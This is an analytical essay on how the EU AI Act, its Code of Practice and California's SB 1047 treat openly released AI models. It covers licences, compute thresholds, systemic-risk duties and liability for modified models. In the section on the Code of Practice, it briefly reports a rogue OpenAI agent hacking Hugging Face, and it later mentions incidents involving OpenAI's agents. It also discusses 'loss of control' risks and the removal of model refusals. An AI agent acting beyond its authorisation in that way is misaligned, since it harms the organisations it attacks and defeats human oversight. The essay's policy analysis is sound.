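Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the licensed work, provided they keep the legal notices and indicate what they have changed. The European Commission accepts attribution requirements of this kind, so the licence qualifies. The developer must also meet the exemption's other conditions. It is not exempt if it publishes weights under Apache 2.0 without describing the model's capabilities and limitations, or if the model poses systemic risk.

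A research-only licence does not qualify for the exemption, because a restriction to research use is the first item on the Commission's list of disqualifying restrictions. It also fails the payment test if the developer sells licences to companies. University researchers may still be able to rely on Article 2(6), which, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, excludes from the Act models specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exclusion depends on the model's purpose, so a company probably could not obtain it by adding a research-only licence to a model built for its products.

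Small research groups also gained from the way the European Commission defined a general-purpose model. The Commission changed the compute threshold it had proposed in its consultation because its examples of models below 10^23 FLOP came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it considered these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. As a result, many such groups will never need the exemption, whatever licence they choose.

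Meta's Llama licence does not qualify because companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a separate licence. The Commission does not name Meta, but its example of a disqualifying term, additional licensing "if monthly active users exceed a certain number", matches this clause almost exactly. It is less clear whether Llama also fails the payment test, because a company might have to negotiate a licence without having to pay for it.

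Meta can reasonably object to this result, because very few companies have 700 million monthly users and the clause has no practical effect on anyone else. The weights are just as public as they would be under Apache 2.0, so the transparency reason for the exemption applies equally. The case for excluding Llama rests on competition, because the companies that can't use it freely are those most able to challenge Meta. A start-up that builds on Llama also knows that it will need Meta's permission if it becomes successful enough, or if a company that large buys it. A strict rule is also easier to apply than a judgement about how many excluded companies are too many.

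Losing the exemption is a modest penalty, because Meta can still publish Llama models in the EU and would have to produce the same documentation as a closed developer. For its most capable models, the licence may not matter. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out that the exemption does not cover frontier models such as those in Meta's newer Muse Spark series, so even an Apache licence would not relieve Meta of the documentation duties. Constantin also reported that the first Muse Spark model was closed when it appeared in April 2026. In September, Meta still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided about version 1.3.

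### The dispute over the term "open source"

The AI Act attached legal consequences to whether a model is open source, a question previously left to developers and their communities. The Open Source Initiative, which had maintained a definition of open-source software for decades, published version 1.0 of a definition for AI in October 2024. Under that definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system.

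The hardest question was how much of the training data a developer had to disclose. According to a member of the Open Source Initiative's staff, developers should release the data under the definition if they can. If they can't, they should explain where others can obtain it and provide the code they used to sort and prepare it. Failing that, they should describe the data in enough detail to reproduce the dataset. The AI Act requires much less of exempt developers, who have to publish a summary of the training content but no code for preparing it. The summary need not be detailed enough to rebuild the dataset.

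Critics use "open-washing" to mean presenting a model as open source while withholding some of what the term implies. Baba Aissa (July 2026) makes this charge in *L'imprécision mène à « l'open-washing »* against the many technology companies that claim to do open source but share only their models' weights. In *Open source and AI*, the French consultancy inno3 extends the criticism to the Act, calling its definition minimalist because it guarantees neither access to training data nor the practical possibility of reproducing a model. In inno3's view, this allows for supposedly open models with restrictive terms of use, such as Llama.

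The charge covers both licences and data, but the Commission's guidelines address only the complaint about licences. A developer that restricts commercial use or limits the number of users does not get the exemption, even if it advertises the model as open source. Developers can still qualify while keeping their datasets secret if they publish the weights under Apache 2.0. The Open Source Initiative would not call such a model open source unless the developer also met its requirements on data and code.

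### The letter from members of the European Parliament

Thirty-one members of the European Parliament made both complaints in a letter sent to the Commission on 10 April 2025, available as the Open Source Initiative's *Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (2025). The signatories included Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act. Most signatories were Social Democrats, but members of the centre-right, liberal, Green and Left groups also signed.

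The letter's signatories criticised Meta by name for banning the use of Llama to train other AI systems and for requiring highly successful developers to negotiate a special licence. They wrote that such AI is free and open only "until a business wants to compete with them". They also objected that companies were withholding code and information about training data, which would make it hard for small firms building on the models to assess privacy, bias and copyright risks or be confident that they themselves complied with the Act.

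The signatories described the exemption as one for AI systems, which would pass the burden of compliance on to those who build on or deploy them. Llama, however, is a family of models, and the exemption for models is much narrower. The Act would have required Meta to publish a training summary and adopt a copyright policy even if the Commission had accepted the Llama licence. The letter's concern about small firms is still fair, because the exemption removes the duty to give them documentation.

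The letter asked the Commission to clarify that models with such restrictions are not open source under the Act, and to consider guidance on what does qualify. The Commission opened a public consultation 12 days later and published its guidelines in July. The signatories got what they wanted on user limits but not on training data, where the Commission added nothing to the Act's publication requirements. The letter may have encouraged the Commission to be explicit about user limits, but the Commission might well have reached the same conclusion without it, because Recital 102 already required that people be able to use and redistribute a model freely.

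### Why developers withhold training data

The usual defence of keeping training data secret is that developers often cannot lawfully publish it. The Open Source Initiative staff member heard versions of this from lawmakers in Brussels. Datasets contain personal information that privacy law protects, and the licence for an artistic work can differ between countries. If a definition required full publication, a single copyrighted image, included by accident and discovered years later, could change the legal status of every model trained on the dataset. A developer that had relied on the exemption would then owe the authorities documentation it had never prepared.

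The staff member also argued on tactical grounds that if the organisation had waited ten years for a perfect definition, one or two large companies would have supplied theirs in the meantime. One large technology company, which the staff member did not name, had been telling lawmakers that open weights were enough to make a model open source. Lawmakers found this definition attractive because it let them avoid the problems with training data.

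The staff member also knew of no system that met the definition without releasing its dataset, and argued that publishing a dataset is almost always preferable to the work of describing it properly. A critic replied that the definition left developers too much room, because a company could classify its data as private, or as obtainable for a fee, and then offer a description that met the wording but gave outsiders little information. The critic expected companies to comply in whichever way caused them the least trouble and legal exposure.

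The legal argument is a strong reason not to publish training data but a weak reason not to describe it. A company that scraped much of the web cannot clear the rights to every page, and a hospital should not publish patient records, but a developer can list its sources, dates and selection methods without reproducing anyone's work. The Act makes roughly the same distinction, letting developers keep the dataset private but requiring both open and closed developers to publish a summary using a template from the AI Office. The summary's usefulness depends on how strictly the AI Office interprets "sufficiently detailed", which the critic predicted would become a "million dollar question".

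### Changes since July 2025

The conditions for the models exemption have stayed the same. In May 2026, the European Commission's page for the guidelines still listed only the version of 18 July 2025, although the Commission has promised to review them as technology and the market develop. But a provider that wrongly relies on the exemption can now be fined, because the rules on models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026).

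Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, Articles 53(2) and 54(6) still have the wording that the Commission quoted in its 2025 guidelines. Article 2(12) still exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency obligations.

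The amendments affect open systems through those exceptions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. Until then, excluding high-risk systems from the open-source exemption has less effect, because closed high-risk systems do not have to meet those requirements yet either.

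Another amendment tightens the rules by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban takes effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*. Because the ban is part of Article 5, systems released under an open-source licence are not exempt.

The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material. The second category could be a serious matter for developers of open image generators. A closed provider can check each image before the user sees it, but someone who has downloaded the program can delete the check. Removing sexual and abusive images from the training data works better for open releases, because the model users download never learned from them.

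Recital 12 makes some allowance for this. Safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification", so a developer would have to guard against simple tricks, but perhaps not against someone who retrains the model. If people do get round the safeguards, the developer must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system, and the recital mentions open-source releases as an example. Providers that keep control of the system, for instance by offering it through a website, may also have to follow up reports of misuse. Open-source developers are still subject to the ban, but the recital limits their duty after release to what they can still do.

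The Open Source Initiative's definition may change sooner than the Commission's. The Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced a series of meetings on the definition's future in November 2026, two years after version 1.0. Stricter rules on training data in the Initiative's definition would widen the gap between the two, but no one would lose the exemption, because the Commission's licence test does not refer to that definition.

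## EU duties for openly released models with systemic risk

A developer whose model is classed as having systemic risk under the AI Act must meet the Article 55 duties on evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity, whatever the model's licence. Several of these duties are written for a provider who still controls the model. Much of the lobbying in 2024 and 2025 therefore concerned the Code of Practice, the voluntary EU document that explains how a provider can meet the duties.

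### How a model enters the tier

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a provider must count the compute used for fine-tuning before and after release, and for generating synthetic training data that it keeps private. If it generated 100 examples and trained on the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model from which it distilled a smaller one. A company can therefore train a very large closed model, distil much of its ability into a small one, and publish the small one without crossing the threshold.

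For a dense language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the guidelines give a simple approximation. Training compute is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

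6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. Llama 3.1 would be well above the threshold even if the true figure were 30 percent lower.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate whether they will cross the threshold before the main training run starts. The notification can therefore be due months before there are any weights to publish.

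The provider can use the notification to argue that its model does not belong in the tier. The provider carries the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts if training is still under way. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason because, in its view, the provider must still assess and mitigate the underlying risks. The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. But the Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and it expects that standard to rise.

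This could help Meta with its older models. Llama 3.1 was on the market before the duties began to apply, so Meta has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. If the extra time also covers notification, Meta could ask the Commission to compare a three-year-old model with the best models of 2027. Meta would have a strong case, and Llama 3.1 might leave the tier before Meta had to carry out any Article 55 duties.

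The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its types of input and output, and its number of registered users. Counting registered users suits a model behind an API better than one that people download without registering. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

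### What the four duties mean after publication

Open developers can meet the evaluation duty more fully than any other. They can finish their tests before publishing and continue testing their own copy afterwards, and outside researchers can test the model without asking permission. Deciding what to test is harder. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the Code's chapter on systemic risk, an assessment should take account of the software that people may build the model into and the computing power available when it runs, as far as the developer can foresee them. A closed provider sets many of these conditions itself, but an open developer has to allow for users who train away the model's refusals, connect it to other tools or give it far more computing time than the developer's own product would. Testers therefore need to try to make the model dangerous, as well as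 test the version the developer intends to publish.

Developers of open models have more ways to mitigate risk before release than after it. Before release, they can filter the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or delay or cancel publication. The guidelines require providers to assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's lifecycle, including its use, but an open developer that discovers a new danger a year after release can only warn people and offer a corrected version. When deciding whether to publish, it therefore has to account for risks that a closed provider could address as they appeared.

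Developers of open models can still report incidents, but they have much less information. The European Commission expects providers to track serious incidents, including deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and major security breaches, and to report them, with possible corrective measures, without undue delay. An open developer has no logs to search, so it usually depends on the press, researchers or companies that use the model to learn of incidents. The duty is still useful because the developer can report the incidents it learns about, but an absence of reports is weak evidence that none have occurred.

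Open release changes the cybersecurity duty most. Before release, the duty matters as much as it does for a closed model, because theft of the weights would take away the developer's chance to finish testing or cancel publication. After release, guarding the published weights against theft is pointless, but the developer still has reason to protect unpublished models and its official download page, where an intruder could replace the weights with a tampered copy.

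### How the Code of Practice treats open weights

Independent experts drafted the Code between late 2024 and July 2025. The third draft made acceptable-use policies optional, which pleased the Open Source Initiative, and they stayed optional in the final Code. On the Code's documentation form, providers either link to their policy or state that none exists.

Under the final Code, signatories commit to protecting a model's weights until they make them available for download or securely delete them. The security commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. Closed developers can rely on this exemption too, so each strong open release reduces the protection the Code requires for weaker closed models. The exemption makes sense if a thief would gain nothing beyond what anyone can download, but general capability is a crude measure of that because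 a less capable model might still be better at one dangerous task.

The Code lets providers choose among several methods for monitoring a model after release. Some, such as analysing users' inputs and outputs, require control of the model. Others work for open releases, including bug bounties, reporting channels and checking public forums and code repositories for signs of misuse. Providers must also give independent evaluators access to the model, which they can do by publishing the weights. Safeguards must be robust enough for the way the provider releases the model, and the Code's examples include resisting fine-tuning attacks. This standard is demanding for developers who publish weights, and how far safeguards can meet it is disputed. The Code also suggests initially withholding the weights as a possible mitigation.

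Hugging Face objected more to the list of risks that every signatory had to assess than to these provisions. The third draft named four: offensive cyber capabilities; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; "harmful manipulation"; and "loss of control", in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face accepted the first because developers could measure it against specific scenarios. It argued that there was no scientific consensus on how to assess the other three, so requiring it set open developers "an impossible challenge". It said large companies could produce something that looked like an assessment, but small teams depended on methods they could share and check. Hugging Face suggested moving the three risks to a second list for at least two years, so that developers who worried about them could continue the research.

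The final Code kept all four. Hugging Face's point about measurement was fair, since a small team cannot show that it has done enough without an agreed standard. But leaving out a risk until good tests exist suits open models poorly, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights if later tests give a bad result. Hugging Face also described loss of control as closer to science fiction than a plausible hazard. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, a rogue OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face itself in July 2026. One incident does not provide a standard test, but it makes the comparison to science fiction hard to maintain.

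Hugging Face was more accurate about who would enter the tier. The drafters expected 5 to 15 companies, but Hugging Face replied that small, focused teams were increasingly building state-of-the-art systems, partly from other people's open work. It also complained that the third draft discouraged developers from sharing evaluation results, which smaller developers needed to assess risks at reasonable cost.

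### Meta's refusal to sign

Meta opposed the Code throughout the drafting. In February 2025, Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, called the draft requirements unworkable and technically unfeasible. On 18 July, eight days after the final version appeared, Kaplan announced that Meta would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Some of the Code's requirements are more specific than the Act, as expected of a document that explains how to comply. The complaint about feasibility is weaker for open models, because by July the drafters had made acceptable-use policies optional, ended the security commitment once a model's weights are published, and accepted forms of monitoring that do not require access to users' conversations. Mistral, which also publishes weights, agreed to sign. Meta may have had good commercial or legal reasons to refuse,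 but they were not specific to open release.

Article 55 still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the Code. Under the guidelines, a company that hasn't signed is expected to explain how else it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's one by one. It may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about its methods. A signatory can ask the Commission to take its commitments into account when setting a fine. Meta can choose different measures, but it probably has to do more to justify them.

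### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the first formal requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they prevented theft, what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and neither Meta nor Mistral immediately answered when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Mätzler, whose firm represents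 providers before the AI Office, confirms that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55.

The Commission's public attention has since gone to closed models. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, when asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, said on 11 September that providers had to get their advanced models under control. In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. By early December, no enforcement action over an open-weight model was publicly known, and no decision had been published on any claim that such a model should leave the tier. It is therefore too early to tell how strictly the AI Office will apply Article 55 to a provider that cannot see who is using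 its model.

### Mistral Large 4 and Chinese open-weight models

Mistral Large 4 is a likely test case. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained it on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips for roughly two months. The Commission's guidelines allow providers to estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. If each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and Mistral achieved 30 to 50 percent of that, the total is between 1.6 and 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The total would fall below the threshold only if Mistral achieved less than about 20 percent. These are rough assumptions, but the model very probably belongs in the systemic-risk tier.

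A second estimate gives a similar result. The model has a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion at a time, so setting P to the full trillion in the formula for dense models would greatly overstate its compute. With P at 49 billion, the model would need about 34 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's examples include two much smaller models trained on 36 trillion tokens. Hugging Face's prediction about the tier looks sound on these figures, since a company with far less hardware than the largest American laboratories can now exceed the threshold.

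If the model is in the tier, Mistral's custom licence does not affect the company's duties. Mistral could still try to rebut the presumption. In a blind test that Mistral published with the weights, graders preferred Large 4's code to that of three leading Chinese open-weight models, but preferred the code of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 in 78 percent of comparisons. A provider could cite such a result to show that its model does not match the most advanced models. This argument would be awkward for Mistral because it also advertised Large 4 as surpassing frontier models in some domains.

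Mistral released the model in stages. It offered a preview through its API on 6 October and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity experts and government authorities before publishing the weights. This resembles the Code's suggestion to withhold the weights at first, and it gave Mistral time to act on the testers' findings while it could still change or cancel the release.

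But the testers did not have the final model. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral used the same three weeks for further training, which raised the model's coding and cyber-defence scores. The score on one test of command-line work rose from 28 to 41 percent. Mistral itself tested the final model's refusals and found that it refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests. Outside testers would have had to repeat their work on the final weights to check whether the new skills also helped attackers. Mistral's refusal rate also does not cover copies that someone has retrained.

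Chinese developers have the same duties if they place a model on the EU market, which the Commission says includes first uploading it to a public repository for download in the EU. The developer that uploads the model is the provider, so a host such as Hugging Face does not take on the duties by storing the file. A Chinese developer can avoid the Act by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU. A company that then builds the model into a product for the EU market may become the provider instead.

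It is harder to establish which Chinese models are in the tier. Mistral reports that Large 4 matches GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, on an index of coding ability, but a more efficient developer might reach similar ability with less than 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Outsiders can count the parameters in published weights but cannot tell from them how many tokens the model was trained on, so they cannot check the provider's compute calculation. The AI Office can ask for the figures or designate a capable model regardless of compute. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, several civil-society groups urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about compute and evaluation results. Under the €15 million alternative, the Commission can threaten a company that has little revenue with a meaningful fine, but collecting it could be difficult if the company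 has no assets in Europe.

### A biology model outside the tier

A model must also count as general-purpose to fall in the systemic-risk tier. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The larger versions, with 7 and 98 billion, are available through an API with safety filters.

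Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They based this on the model's documentation and their own judgement, and did not test whether ESM3 helps anyone in practice. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. The paper is therefore better evidence of a gap in the law than of the danger ESM3 poses.

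The gap comes mainly from the Commission's guidelines. Their rough test for a general-purpose model requires it to generate language, images or video, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also list models of weather patterns or physical systems as examples outside the Act's scope if they can perform only a narrow set of tasks. The Act itself is less clear, because it requires "significant generality" without defining it, and Annex XIII names biological sequences among the types of input and output that the Commission may consider when designating a systemic-risk model. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so a dangerous specialised model can still fall outside the tier.

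The downloadable version probably also falls below the test's 10^23 FLOP threshold. Qureshi and colleagues put it above the threshold, but it has 1.4 billion parameters and they report 771 billion training tokens. With those figures, the Commission's formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly one-fifteenth of the threshold. Removing the language requirement would therefore not be enough to bring the model into scope, unless the Commission also treated a model below 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose, which the guidelines allow in exceptional cases.

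Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission interpret "generality" broadly enough to cover many tasks within one science, designate ESM3 on that basis and revise its guidelines. Legislators could also amend the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to pose systemic risk, or the EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with military uses. The first route is the quickest, but Qureshi and colleagues describe restricting access as the typical mitigation for such a model. That would do little about the copies of ESM3 already in circulation.

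## Who answers for a model that others have modified

The EU's duties for systemic-risk models fall on the provider, but anyone who downloads a published model can modify it. If a modified version helps someone cause a disaster, the law could hold the original developer responsible, whoever modified the model, or both. California's legislators changed their answer several times in 2024 as they amended SB 1047, and the European Commission gave a different answer in July 2025.

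### February to May 2024: no limit on modification

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), in February 2024. That version counted any copy of another model, modified or not, and any combination of a model with other software as a "derivative model". Only an "entirely independently trained" model fell outside the definition. The main duties applied to developers of covered models that were not derivatives, so a company that modified someone else's model was exempt from those duties, however extensive its changes.

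This meant that a company could download a covered model, train it further with ten times the original computing power, and still have only a derivative, because it had not started from scratch. Little of the original model's behaviour might survive, but the first developer would still have to guard against misuse of the new model, while the company that retrained it would have almost no duties.

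The first developer's duties were also heaviest in this version. Before training, it had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties. It had to allow for later modifications, and a capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out. A developer that could not exclude the possibility needed reasonable safeguards before release to prevent people from causing critical harm with the model or a derivative, and from using the model to create a derivative that caused such harm. It also had to set reasonable requirements for anyone who built derivatives.

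The developer had to review its safeguards periodically, as far as was reasonably necessary to ensure that users "cannot remove or bypass" them. Only a developer that hasn't published the model's weights can even try to ensure this.

The 16 April version of the California bill made the early safety determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". It also protected developers who made a good-faith error, reported it in time and stopped operating the model until they complied with the other duties. The definition of a derivative model stayed the same until June.

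### June 2024: 25 percent, then a fixed amount

On 5 June, the California Legislature closed the gap by providing that a model was no longer a derivative if someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuners needed to know the original figure to apply this test, so a developer that let people fine-tune its model had to give them enough information to tell whether they had exceeded the threshold.

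The amendments also relaxed what the first developer had to show. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that a developer seeking the limited duty exemption now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model had no hazardous capability, instead of ruling out the possibility. The bill specified that this standard did not require full or practical certainty.

The 25 percent rule released the original developer from responsibility for a modified model without clearly assigning it to the modifier. The modifier had the main duties only if its version was itself a covered model, and the bill did not specify whether the original training counted towards the thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million. If the original training did not count, a company could have fine-tuned a model with 30 percent of the original compute, and nobody would have had duties for the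 result.

*SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed a rule without this problem. The Assembly amended the bill two days later. Under the proposed rule, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP would become the developer of a new covered model. Fine-tuning with less compute would produce a "covered model derivative", and the first developer's duties would extend to it. Unmodified copies and copies combined with other software would also be derivatives.

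The two June rules set the same threshold for an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. For larger models, the new fixed threshold made the modifier responsible at a lower amount of compute than the percentage rule did. If the original model took 10^27 FLOP to train, for instance, the modifier had to use more than 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP to become responsible under the percentage rule, but only more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP under the fixed one.

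The committee also closed a loophole for developers' own copies of their models. The earlier versions exempted derivatives from most duties and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a developer could train a model, copy it to other hardware and argue that the copy was exempt. The amendments made developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives.

The committee doubted that a first developer could guarantee a model's safety up to the new 30 percent threshold. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or at most about 200,000 tokens. On these rough figures, a modifier could use nearly 4 trillion tokens, about 20 million times as many as it takes to begin changing a model's behaviour, and the first developer would still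 be responsible.

The committee's remedy was to let a new state body adjust the compute thresholds from 2027. That could have corrected a threshold that was somewhat too high, but not a mismatch this large. A threshold low enough to catch every fine-tune that changes a model's behaviour would have classed many hobbyists and small companies as developers of covered models.

### August 2024: the $10 million minimum

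In July, Foley & Lardner still described the threshold for fine-tuned models purely in terms of computing power. Legislators added a minimum cost in August. Under the bill the California Legislature passed, a fine-tuned model counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices. The bill's 22 August text already had this wording.

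Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the three organisations that sponsored the bill. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing for fine-tuning would have no obligations as a developer. The agency in charge could change the compute threshold from 2027, but no state agency could lower the dollar amount, which would change only with inflation.

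The dollar minimum would have made little difference in mid-2024, when 10^26 FLOP cost roughly $100 million and a fine-tune of 3 × 10^25 FLOP cost about $30 million. But computing gets cheaper, and once the price had fallen by two-thirds, the minimum would have begun to exempt companies that the compute threshold alone would have covered.

Another amendment dealt with models that several parties had fine-tuned. People who download an open model may not know how much fine-tuning others have already done. Calvin explained that each person would have obligations only after using the full threshold amount alone. This gave companies a reason to split a large fine-tune between them, but Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop deliberate evasion, though no court ever tested that.

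The August text also contained what looks like a drafting error. The legislators put the words "exceeds ten million dollars" into the definition of a derivative as well as the definition of a new covered model. Read literally, the text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If someone removed a model's refusals for $200, the result would not have been a covered model, and it would have been a derivative only if they combined it with other software.

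The legislators can hardly have intended this, since cheap fine-tuning was the case that most worried the committee. It might not have mattered in court, because the first developer still had duties for the original model. These included testing for the effects of later fine-tuning and not releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of materially enabling critical harm. A court could have found that the original enabled the harm even if the law had no term for the modified copy. But a developer would have had a good technical argument in its defense.

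### Duties before release and liability after harm

The final bill required the first developer to take reasonable care, which Calvin described as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Most of the duties applied before anything had gone wrong. The developer's safety protocol had to describe how its tests dealt with fine-tuning, added tools and the removal of safeguards. The developer also had to keep records of its pre-release assessment that were detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It had to take reasonable care to put safeguards on the model and its derivatives, and to make any harm they caused traceable to them.

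The legislators also reworded the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. According to Foley & Lardner, the July version asked whether the model or a derivative "can" cause or enable critical harm. The final version changed this to whether it "will" cause or materially enable such harm. The earlier wording could have covered a model capable of harm in some far-fetched case, while the later wording emphasized how likely the harm was and how much the model contributed to it.

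After release, the developer had much lighter duties concerning other people's copies. It had to report only safety incidents that affected its own model or derivatives it controlled, so it did not have to monitor every modified version. It still had to reassess its safeguards each year, but for published weights it could apply the lessons only to its next model.

If a developer neglected these duties and no harm followed, the state's Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant one only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. Until August, the bill also allowed courts to impose a civil penalty for the breach alone. The final bill reserved that penalty for violations that caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or that created an imminent threat to public safety.

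The Attorney General therefore had to show both a violation and its consequences. A developer that had taken reasonable care was not liable under the bill merely because a stranger later used its model in an attack. The harm also had to depend significantly on the model. A developer had not materially enabled an attack if the attacker could have carried it out just as easily without the model. The February version similarly counted only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model.

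SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that waived liability for a violation, or shifted it to users in exchange for access. Open-source licences routinely disclaim liability, but such a disclaimer would not have protected a developer that released a model in breach of the bill. The bill also left other laws in place, so someone injured by a modified model could still have sued the original developer for negligence.

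### Can a developer vouch for strangers?

Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and others objected that no developer can guarantee what others will do with published weights. The California Chamber of Commerce made the same argument in comments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted. The Chamber wanted the user who intended harm to be liable, because a developer "could not foresee, let alone block" every conceivable use.

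The objection has some merit even if the law requires only reasonable care. Other people can modify a model in far more ways than its developer can test. They may train it on specialised data that the developer chose to leave out, or connect it to tools that did not exist when it was published. An open developer can't recall the weights, so the decision to release them is critical. To a jury judging that decision after a catastrophe, the risk may look more obvious than it did beforehand. A cautious company might therefore keep its weights private, which would also deprive people who would use them harmlessly.

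Supporters replied that the bill did not require developers to guarantee what strangers did with their models. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that developers did not have to "fully prevent all harms", and that reasonable care was already the default standard in common law. A developer can't know who will misuse its model, but it can predict that someone will remove the refusals from a popular one. Before release, it can remove them from its own copy and test how much the altered model helps someone plan an attack. If the help is significant, the developer can still withhold the weights. On this view, developers should take more care over a release because they lose control of the model afterwards.

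The reply is convincing when a modifier removes safeguards, because removal is cheap and predictable and relies on abilities the first developer created. It is less convincing when the modifier adds a new ability. If someone trains a model on a large collection of virology data, the first developer may have contributed little beyond general competence. The final bill's tests of reasonable care and material contribution could have accounted for this, but a developer would not have known in advance how a court would apply them.

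The bill directed courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with other developers' protocols for comparably powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison could have put open developers at a disadvantage, because a closed competitor's protocol might include monitoring and the ability to cut off users. The bill did not specify whether a court should discount measures that are impossible after open release.

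Opponents were also right that the bill could have treated open and closed releases of the same model differently. Suppose a model can give real help with a biological weapon, but reliably refuses to while it runs on the developer's servers. The developer might lawfully offer it through an API but not publish its weights, because people could then remove the refusals. Supporters could regard this as the bill working properly, while opponents saw it as a restriction on open release, even though the bill never mentioned one. The two sides disagreed more about whether such a model should ever be open than about how the bill worked.

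### Which claims about the bill were accurate

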